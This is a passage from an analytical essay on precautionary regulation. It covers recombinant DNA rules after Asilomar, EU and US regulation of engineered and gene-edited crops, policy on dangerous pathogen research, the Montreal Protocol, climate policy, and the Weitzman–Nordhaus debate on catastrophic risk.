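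$$10^9 \times 10^{-8} = 10$$

survivors, while a spill of ten litres would leave 100,000. That is one reason why the Asilomar statement also postponed experiments above ten litres if the product might be harmful.

Physical and biological barriers also fail for different reasons. A torn filter does not make a weakened bacterium any hardier. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, by contrast, one fire disabled several safety systems at once. The laboratory's layers of containment were therefore closer to independent than those in many reactors, as long as someone had tested the bacteria properly.

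The NIH guidelines were binding only on researchers with NIH funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

### How the rules loosened

Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain, K-12, was to start an epidemic. NIH had also promised frequent revisions without creating a procedure for making them. The rules hardly changed for two and a half years while officials held hearings and fought lawsuits.

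Opponents sued to stop an experiment designed to measure the danger of recombinant DNA. NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin wanted to put DNA from a mouse virus into the K-12 strain of E. coli and expose mice to the bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory. The court let them proceed in 1978. They found that the viral DNA was far less infectious inside the bacteria than the virus was on its own, and in most tests it did not infect the mice.

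The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and set out a procedure for further changes. In 1980 NIH relaxed the requirements for K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in 1981 it exempted most of that work. Also in 1981, David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

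No known epidemic has come from this research, but that is weak evidence that the containment rules worked, because the hazard turned out to be much smaller than scientists had feared. The better evidence in favour of the rules is that they delayed research only a little. One Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work on the insulin gene under the required containment, but American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, only eight years after the pause.

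The rules could loosen quickly because scientists could test the hazard on a small scale, in sealed rooms, without risking a disaster. It also helped that the people the rules inconvenienced sat on the committee that revised them. Regulators can't count on either advantage with other technologies.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics objected that scientists themselves had decided both to stop the research and to resume it. Senator Edward Kennedy praised them for thinking about the consequences of their work but thought it inadequate for them to decide alone. In *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo calls the participants an elite group. Their expertise was narrow, and the lack of infection specialists unexpectedly made the first rules too strict.

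NIH responded to the criticism by adding 14 members to its committee, including six who were not biologists. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and asked a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to hear both sides. After several months the panel let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Its decision is good evidence that laypeople can judge a technical risk sensibly if they have enough time.

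Asilomar's narrow agenda is harder to excuse. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans to reach agreement on laboratory safety. In 1982 NIH's committee also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty against biological weapons already covered it. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union was secretly using genetic engineering in a large weapons programme. The worst known misuse of the technology was in an area that Asilomar had left out, although an NIH guideline would not have stopped Soviet scientists.

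### Regulating the product or the process

In 1986, when engineered crops were ready for the field, the Reagan administration decided that existing laws were enough to regulate them. Under its framework, the Agriculture Department checks whether a plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates plants that make their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food. Since 1992 the FDA has treated most foods from engineered crops like other foods, and developers consult it voluntarily before selling them.

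In 1990 Europe instead required prior approval for releasing any genetically modified organism, whatever its new traits. Breeders have used chemicals to cause random mutations in oilseed rape and then selected plants that survive a herbicide. European farmers can grow those plants without special approval, but a plant with similar tolerance from an inserted gene needs a full risk assessment. The two could affect weeds and wildlife in much the same way.

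Regulating the process made more sense in 1990, when regulators had little experience with inserted genes and could not rule out surprises. The case for it weakens as experience accumulates, unless the law can take that experience into account.

The American approach also had odd gaps. The Agriculture Department's authority depended largely on whether developers had used DNA from a plant pest, so some companies avoided review by using other DNA. In 2000, a maize variety that regulators had approved only for animal feed, because it might cause allergies, turned up in taco shells and prompted a recall. Federal scientists tested people who reported reactions and found no evidence that the maize was responsible, but the authorities had failed to keep feed and food apart.

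### The European stoppage

European governments lost public trust over mad cow disease just as the first shipments of engineered soya arrived from the United States in 1996. After October 1998 the European Union approved no new engineered crops for more than five years. In June 1999 five countries declared they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The Union adopted those rules in 2003 and approved an engineered sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

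The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel ruled against Europe, finding that Europe's general halt to approvals had caused "undue delay". The panel also found that nine national bans lacked a proper risk assessment, since the Union's scientific committees had already assessed those products. It did not decide whether engineered crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale.

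Since 2003 the procedure has worked roughly as follows:

1. A company applies, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks.
2. The European Commission drafts a decision.
3. Member states vote. Approval or rejection needs a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant at least 55% of the countries with at least 65% of the population.
4. If neither side reaches that threshold, the Commission decides.

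Member states almost never reach the threshold. For food and feed, the Commission has usually gone on to approve the product, so Europe allows imports of dozens of engineered crops and feeds large amounts of engineered soya to its livestock. For cultivation, the Commission has mostly avoided deciding. The application for an insect-resistant maize called 1507 dates from 2001 and received favourable scientific opinions from 2005. In 2013 a European court ruled that the Commission had failed to act on it. The next year, 19 of the 28 member states opposed approval and five supported it, but the opponents did not represent enough people to reject the application. The Commission still left it undecided for years.

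Farmers in the European Union, mostly in Spain, have therefore grown only one engineered crop on a significant scale, an insect-resistant maize that the Union approved in 1998. In 2015 the Union let countries ban cultivation without citing a safety risk, and 17 countries and four regions did so. This was more honest than inventing scientific objections, but it did not create a way to get crops approved. Europe had a working approval process for imports and almost none for cultivation, even though much of the public's original concern was about eating the food.

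### What the evidence shows about harm

In 2016, the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and other publications and found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were riskier to health than other foods. They also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them. They found no pattern of differences in cancer, obesity, diabetes, autism or food allergies that would implicate the crops. Such comparisons could reveal a large effect but might miss a small one.

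The committee found no conclusive evidence that engineered crops themselves had caused environmental problems, but it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Farmers had sprayed the same herbicide, glyphosate, on tolerant crops year after year, which favoured the few weeds that survived it. Companies then sold crops that tolerated dicamba, an older herbicide that drifts easily. One university scientist estimated that dicamba damaged 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans in 2017.

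Some later work is more worrying. In 2023 the economists Mateus Dias, Rudi Rocha and Rodrigo Soares used the spread of engineered soya in Brazil to estimate glyphosate's effects on people downstream, and attributed about 500 extra infant deaths a year to the herbicide. In 2025 Emmett Reynier and Edward Rubin found lower birth weights in the rural American counties where engineered seeds had increased glyphosate use the most. Both teams inferred exposure from geography, so other changes in farming could explain part of the results.

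If these findings hold up, the danger comes from the extra weedkiller farmers spray, not from eating the altered plant. Neither legal tradition is well designed to catch this danger. In the United States, different agencies regulate the plant and the weedkiller. European assessments consider how farmers will manage an engineered crop, but a non-engineered crop with the same tolerance to the weedkiller is exempt from them.

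### What delay cost

Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that engineered crops had raised yields by 22% on average and farmers' profits by 68%, while cutting pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries and for insect-resistant crops. European farmers had less to gain. Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that restrictions on engineered crops cost them between €443 million and €929 million a year, which is less than 1% of the value of their crops.

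The larger losses may fall outside Europe. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated in 2022 that if Europe grew engineered crops as widely as the United States does, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5% of Europe's farm emissions. Most of the reduction would come from producing more food in Europe and clearing less land elsewhere. The estimate depends on a model of world trade and on yield data largely from outside Europe.

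Critics of European caution most often cite golden rice, which contains a nutrient that the body turns into vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the rice. But the rice was not ready for part of that decade, because early versions yielded poorly in trials. European law also did not apply in India, although fear of losing European customers made some poorer countries wary of engineered crops. The true loss is probably well below the estimate but could still be much larger than Europe's own losses.

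### Consent, ecology and market power

Defenders of the European rules appeal to consumer choice as well as proof of harm. Many consumers objected to eating engineered food, but without labels they could not refuse it as a patient can refuse a medicine. This is a strong argument for labelling and tracing, but a much weaker one for blocking a crop that other people want to grow and buy.

Ecologists pointed out that seeds and pollen spread. An engineered lawn grass escaped from American field trials in 2003 and still grows wild in parts of Oregon. Britain used its pause to study ecologists' concerns, growing engineered and ordinary crops side by side on more than 200 fields from 2000 to 2002. Weeds, bees and butterflies were scarcer in the engineered beet and oilseed rape, while engineered maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize. The differences came from how farmers used weedkillers.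 Precaution worked well here because the delay answered a specific question, and the answer differed from crop to crop.

The third concern was market power. Four companies now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed, and they patent engineered varieties. But expensive approvals protect large companies from small competitors. Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026) reports that European approval takes more than ten years and costs up to €10 million, which few university laboratories or small breeders could afford. Competition law and patent reform seem better suited to the problem than expensive approvals.

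### Europe's new rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place and often adds nothing from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. The European Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the law was unfit for many of them. Inspectors also could not always enforce it, because no test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA.

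The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted in June, divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and limits the size and number of their genetic changes. Once authorities verify that a plant qualifies, the older rules no longer apply to it. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, as well as those that tolerate herbicides or make known insecticides. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

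According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), Category 1 seed must carry a label but food from those plants need not, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Countries can still ban growing Category 2 plants. According to the European Commission, the law took effect on July 16, 2026, but its rules apply only from July 17, 2028. The Commission must write the detailed procedures before then.

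The new EU law only partly makes the switch from regulating the process to regulating the product that AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes. It still covers only certain techniques, and a plant with a gene from an unrelated species stays under the old rules even if its new trait is harmless. The exclusion of herbicide tolerance does fit the evidence on harm, because that trait has the best-documented problems.

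Inf'OGM, a French group critical of engineered crops, expects the law to deregulate the vast majority of the new plants. Edited plants can still be patented, though the law requires developers to declare their patents and the Commission to study the effects. According to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*, the countries that backed the compromise held about 66% of the Union's population, barely above the 65% required.

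The new rules will first be used ten years after the court's ruling. NIH took about two and a half years to make its first major revision after Asilomar, and its director found even that painfully slow. NIH could change a guideline itself, whereas Europe needed new legislation.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Asilomar dealt mainly with unexpected accidents. A harder problem arises when an experiment may deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous, usually to learn how natural pandemics start. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year, and journals published both studies in 2012.

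In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more harmful or transmissible. NIH later exempted some of the affected projects. The dispute was partly about how likely the work was to start a pandemic, which no accident record could settle. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting one. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, put the chance for that laboratory at about one in 33 billion a year. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is more than three million times Fouchier's. If a pandemic killed ten million people, the expected toll would be at least 1,000 deaths per laboratory-year on their estimate and practically zero on his.

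The government ended the pause in December 2017. Funding agencies would now refer risky proposals to a departmental panel, which weighed the benefits against the dangers before any money went out. Review before funding was a sound idea, but the agencies decided what to refer, and the panel reviewed only three projects in its first several years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the health department had not explained how likely a dangerous result had to be before an agency should refer a project.

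### The 2025 order and what followed

Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and the dispute increased pressure for tighter rules. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new harmful properties. The White House missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay (Reason, 2025).

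The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. A single independent body reviews proposals that might come close to meeting these criteria and should normally decide within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

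The independent body addresses a weakness of the 2017 system, in which agencies screened research that they wanted to fund. Scientists must still judge first whether their own work is covered, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they decide it isn't. Audits and a five-year ban should encourage honest answers if scientists can tell which work is covered.

The new US policy on high-risk pathogen research covers any biological agent and takes the possible consequences into account, whereas earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to deter infectious disease research generally. About half of the 40 projects suspended since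 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that infectious disease specialists also warn that the limits could weaken preparation for outbreaks.

The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The policy called for the independent body by October 2026 and guidance to institutions by November. Private research is the largest gap. Institutions with federal funding must report risky projects that others pay for, but a company that takes no federal money has no such duty, and closing the gap would require a new law. The same is true of American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

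In August 2026 NIH also proposed replacing the guidelines it first issued in 1976. The draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover natural pathogens as well as engineered organisms and would reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Coverage under the existing guidelines depends on the technique used, so they include some harmless engineered bacteria but not a natural microbe that could kill the person handling it. Other federal rules cover the most dangerous natural microbes. While NIH has regulated laboratory work by its process, the United States has regulated engineered crops largely as products since 1986.

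### The European position

The European Union has no equivalent of the American funding ban. Its law on the contained use of modified microbes sorts work into four classes of risk, much as the Asilomar statement did, and laboratories need official consent before starting work in the two highest. The law covers private companies as well as universities, which is a clear advantage over rules tied to federal grants. But officials mainly ask whether a laboratory can contain the organism, not whether the knowledge gained is worth the risk of creating the organism.

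In 2012 the Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing the bird flu results abroad, which it granted. By then the experiments were finished, so the government could control only the information. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to carry out screening, including for private customers.

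Official consent also does not guarantee containment. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through leaking drains at a research site in Pirbright, England, and infected nearby herds. The agriculture ministry had licensed and inspected the site while being one of its main customers. Britain later gave the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, which had taken over offshore safety after Piper Alpha for much the same reason.

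## Ozone depletion and climate change

A reactor, an oil platform or a laboratory threatens its surroundings first, and one government can regulate it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and carbon dioxide spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone and remains exposed to other countries' emissions. Governments have largely solved this problem for the ozone layer but not for the climate. Both cases offer better evidence of whether a policy is working than reactor accidents do, because scientists can measure the gases continuously instead of waiting for a disaster.

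### From spray cans to the Antarctic

The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the layer. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because these gases are stable and hardly toxic. Molina and Rowland realised that this stability would let the molecules drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

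The United States acted on the hypothesis anyway. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported it in 1976, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in most spray cans. The ban cost little, since other propellants were often cheaper and many shoppers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

Britain and France, whose chemical companies exported CFCs, resisted restrictions on them. In 1980 the European Community capped its CFC production capacity and told members to cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30% from the 1976 level. These measures required very little because factories already had spare capacity and sales had already fallen. Vogel uses this case, among others, to argue that the stricter rules later shifted to Europe.

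The United States gradually lost its lead too. Between 1979 and 1984 the National Academy cut its forecast of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped looking for substitutes. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back around its 1974 level, so the spray-can ban had delayed growth by roughly a decade.

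In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted such a hole, because the models left out reactions on polar cloud particles that let chlorine destroy ozone much faster. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

American producers had meanwhile begun to support international limits, which they preferred to another ban that applied only to them. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and strong evidence that chlorine was responsible came two weeks later from aircraft that had flown through it. Governments therefore acted after a frightening measurement of the hole but before they had proof of its cause.

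### How the Montreal Protocol works

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. But in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

The treaty made these changes easier by letting its members speed up the cuts without ratifying a new agreement. Members first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries binds every member, including those that voted against. Members have never needed a vote. Adding a new chemical to the treaty is slower because it takes an amendment that each country must ratify.

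Standing panels supply the evidence for these decisions. One assesses the atmosphere, another the effects of ultraviolet light, and a third the available technology and its cost. They report at least every four years. Many members of the technology panel came from companies that used CFCs, so they could tell negotiators which substitutes worked. This created a risk of regulatory capture, but companies that had found a substitute had a strong reason to report it, because a faster ban would hurt their slower competitors.

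Trade restrictions put pressure on countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more of the world market. The restrictions probably helped persuade South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, to join in 1992.

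China and India wanted money before they would join the treaty. In 1990 the richer countries set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund has cost them roughly $5 billion since then. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier budgets.

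### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled an atmosphere without the Montreal Protocol, assuming that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would grow by 3% a year. In the model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the midday summer sun in a city like Washington could burn fair skin in about five minutes. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues added the effects on the climate and estimated about 2.5°C of extra warming by the end of the century, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases and plants damaged by ultraviolet light would absorb less carbon dioxide.

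These studies show how dangerous the chemicals were, but they probably exaggerate what the treaty achieved. Governments would hardly have allowed production to grow for 80 years while skin cancer rates rose sharply. A fairer comparison would be with a later treaty or separate national bans, and nobody knows how much damage would have occurred under either.

The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Since about 2000, the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment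 is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to the American agency NOAA (2026), the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. Newman estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

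### Leaks and loopholes

In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan were used to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. In the simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, the emissions up to that point did very little damage. The simulations also showed that recovery would have been delayed by about two years if the new CFC-11 had gone into foam, which leaks for decades, and production had taken another ten years to stop.

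The treaty's exemption for chemicals that factories turn into other products may do more harm than the illegal production did. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline. Production has instead grown, and *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical losses at 3.6%, about seven times the assumed rate. The paper projects that, if nothing changes, these emissions will delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by six to 11 years.

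Companies also replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's members responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment should prevent 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to an estimate from the 2022 assessment repeated in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with strong support from American manufacturers that sold replacements for HFCs.

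Emissions monitoring under the treaty still has gaps. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, are well above what countries report, and there are few monitoring stations in Africa, South America and much of Asia. At the November 2026 meeting, members asked for more analysis of HFC-23 but could not agree on the terms for hosting new stations.

### Why carbon dioxide was harder

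About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and CFCs brought in only around 2% of DuPont's revenue. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply about 80% of the world's energy. Regulators could track CFCs from a few factories, whereas carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cement works, ships and more than a billion vehicles.

The estimated costs of the two treaties differed just as widely. EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion if only the United States cut CFCs, so on those figures cutting was worthwhile whatever other countries did. Sunstein later contrasted these figures with an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which put American costs at $325 billion and American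 benefits at $12 billion. The Kyoto estimate left out most of the risk of catastrophe and now looks dated, because solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper. But it helps explain why the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty like Kyoto.

Such numbers reflect free-riding, or enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and a country suffers 2% of it. Preventing the tonne is worth $4 to that country, so it will refuse a cut that costs $50, even though the world would gain a net $150. If every country reasons this way, almost none will cut their emissions.

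Organised opposition made this worse. Oil, coal and car companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, which attacked the science and the Kyoto Protocol through the 1990s. Exxon's own scientists had by then forecast global warming quite accurately, as Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023. CFC makers also fought regulation for a decade, but they changed sides once they expected to sell the substitutes. Oil companies cannot switch to wind power nearly as easily.

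Compensating poorer countries is also harder at the scale of climate change. In 2024 richer countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year in climate finance for them by 2035, more than 1,000 times the Multilateral Fund's yearly budget.

### Carbon pricing in Europe and reversals in the United States

The European Union's main tool against climate change is an emissions trading system, which began in 2005. Officials set a cap on emissions from power stations, heavy industry and flights within Europe, and lower it every year. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to companies that can't.

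Governments at first issued too many allowances in the EU's emissions trading system, and in 2013 the price fell below €5 a tonne. A reserve that removes surplus allowances helped lift the price above €50 by 2021. By 2024 the power stations and factories in the system emitted about half as much as in 2005.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because renewable power got cheaper and industry shrank after the 2008 financial crisis. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin compared sectors inside and outside the system and estimated that it prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or about 4% of the total. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues found that regulated French manufacturers cut their emissions by around 15% relative to similar firms, with no sign that they produced less or moved the pollution elsewhere. Most precautionary regulation in Europe has weaker evidence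 about its outcomes.

EU law requires net emissions to fall by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and to reach zero by 2050. In 2026 the EU added a target of 90% for 2040, but countries may meet up to five percentage points of it by paying for cuts abroad. To win enough votes, governments also delayed a carbon price on heating and road fuels from 2027 to 2028.

American climate policy has depended on who is president. Congress has never put a price on carbon, though Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, counts carbon pricing among useful policies that remain unused. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 and cut back many of them in 2025. The United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement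 was negotiated.

Most federal climate rules rested on EPA's formal 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit pollution from new cars that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as pollutants. In February 2026 EPA rescinded this endangerment finding and repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

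EPA based the repeal mainly on law, arguing that the relevant part of the Act covers pollution that harms people locally or regionally and that Congress had never clearly given it power over global warming. A National Academies committee had concluded in September 2025 that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. States and health groups challenged the repeal in court. If the courts accept EPA's reading, a later president could not restore the rules without Congress. The policy lasted only 16 years, even though the Act's wording is about as precautionary as American law gets.

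By 2023 the European Union's emissions were more than a third below their 1990 level, while American emissions were only slightly below theirs. The gap overstates the effect of policy, because communist-era industry in Eastern Europe collapsed after 1990 and the American population grew by about a third. American emissions have also fallen since 2005, largely because cheap gas replaced coal.

### Expected warming and the catastrophic tail

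In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme's central estimate was about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Much of the uncertainty concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C for sensitivity and a 90% range of 2°C to 5°C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance that it exceeds 5°C. If warming rose in proportion to sensitivity, a sensitivity of 5°C would raise the projected 2.8°C to about 4.7°C, although the oceans would delay some of that warming beyond 2100.

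An unlikely outcome can make up much of the expected loss. Suppose that climate change has a 95% chance of costing 3% of the world's income and a 5% chance of costing 40%. The expected loss is

$$0.95 \times 3\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 4.85\%$$

and the unlikely outcome accounts for about two-fifths of it.

Martin Weitzman took this argument to its limit in 2009 with what he called the dismal theorem. Imagine a ladder of disasters, each of which halves people's consumption compared with the one before. Under a common assumption about how much people value money when they are poor, each halving doubles the harm. Let $r$ be the probability of each disaster divided by the probability of the one before. The expected loss is then

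$$E[\text{loss}] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p_n L_n, \qquad p_n \propto r^{\,n}, \quad L_n \propto 2^n$$

so each step contributes $2r$ times as much as the one before. If each disaster is a third as likely as the last, the contributions shrink and the sum is finite. If each is 60% as likely, every step adds 20% more than the previous one, and the sum has no finite value. The probability of extreme loss is falling, but more slowly than the loss is growing.

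Economists call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls slowly. Weitzman argued that limited data produce fat tails almost automatically. Someone who knew the exact spread of possible temperatures could use a bell curve, on which extreme values quickly become negligible. But scientists have to estimate the spread from a short record, and allowing for the chance that they have underestimated it makes extreme values much more likely.

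Weitzman accepted that real losses must have a limit. The answer then depends on where the analyst sets that limit, and the right one cannot be determined from data. In the 60% example, ending the ladder at step 20 instead of step 10 makes the expected loss seven times larger, although the added disasters have a combined probability of only 0.6%.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for economic models of climate change, objected that the theorem depends on treating the loss of nearly all consumption as infinitely bad. People who believed that would give up almost everything to avoid the tiniest chance of it, and nobody behaves that way. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids, rogue experiments and many other dangers, leaving people to "drown in a sea of anxiety".

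He also doubted the climate scenario itself, because a true catastrophe would require the climate to be improbably sensitive, the damage improbably high, and scientists and governments improbably complacent as the danger signs appeared. Rendall (2017), in the workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, recounts this objection and Weitzman's answer. Suppose one adviser says that a house like yours almost never burns down, another says that you need full insurance, and both seem equally credible. Weitzman thought it would be foolish to choose between them by tossing a coin, because being uninsured in a fire is far worse than buying insurance you turn out not to need.

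Rendall describes a homeowner who thinks it 60% likely that the annual chance of a fire is one in 10,000 and 40% likely that it is one in 1,000. Insurance that pays $500,000 after a fire is then worth about $230 a year, so a $200 premium is worth paying even though the lower estimate is probably right. Rendall also answers the objection that this reasoning would make us anxious about every imaginable catastrophe. The losses are enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter, and for most imagined catastrophes there is no more reason to fear acting than not acting. Climate change is different because physics explains why more greenhouse gas is more dangerous than less.

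Nordhaus seems right about the theorem and Weitzman about the policy. An infinite expected loss cannot guide decisions, but a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the tail is also wrong, possibly by a large factor. They disagreed less about what to do than their mathematical dispute suggests, since Nordhaus had long supported a carbon tax. Weitzman used the studies of the time to estimate a small but real chance of 10°C or even 20°C of warming, which now looks much too high in light of later research. The damage that 4°C or 5°C would do is still very uncertain.

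The weakest part of Nordhaus's reply is his confidence that governments would respond to danger signs. Economists have tested a version of this assumption in the laboratory.

### Games with a hidden threshold

Some parts of the climate may have tipping points, such as a temperature beyond which an ice sheet keeps collapsing whatever people do. In theory, a tipping point should help countries cooperate. If they all know where the threshold is, and one country's failure would push all of them past it, each has a selfish reason to do its share. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such a case nature enforces the agreement.

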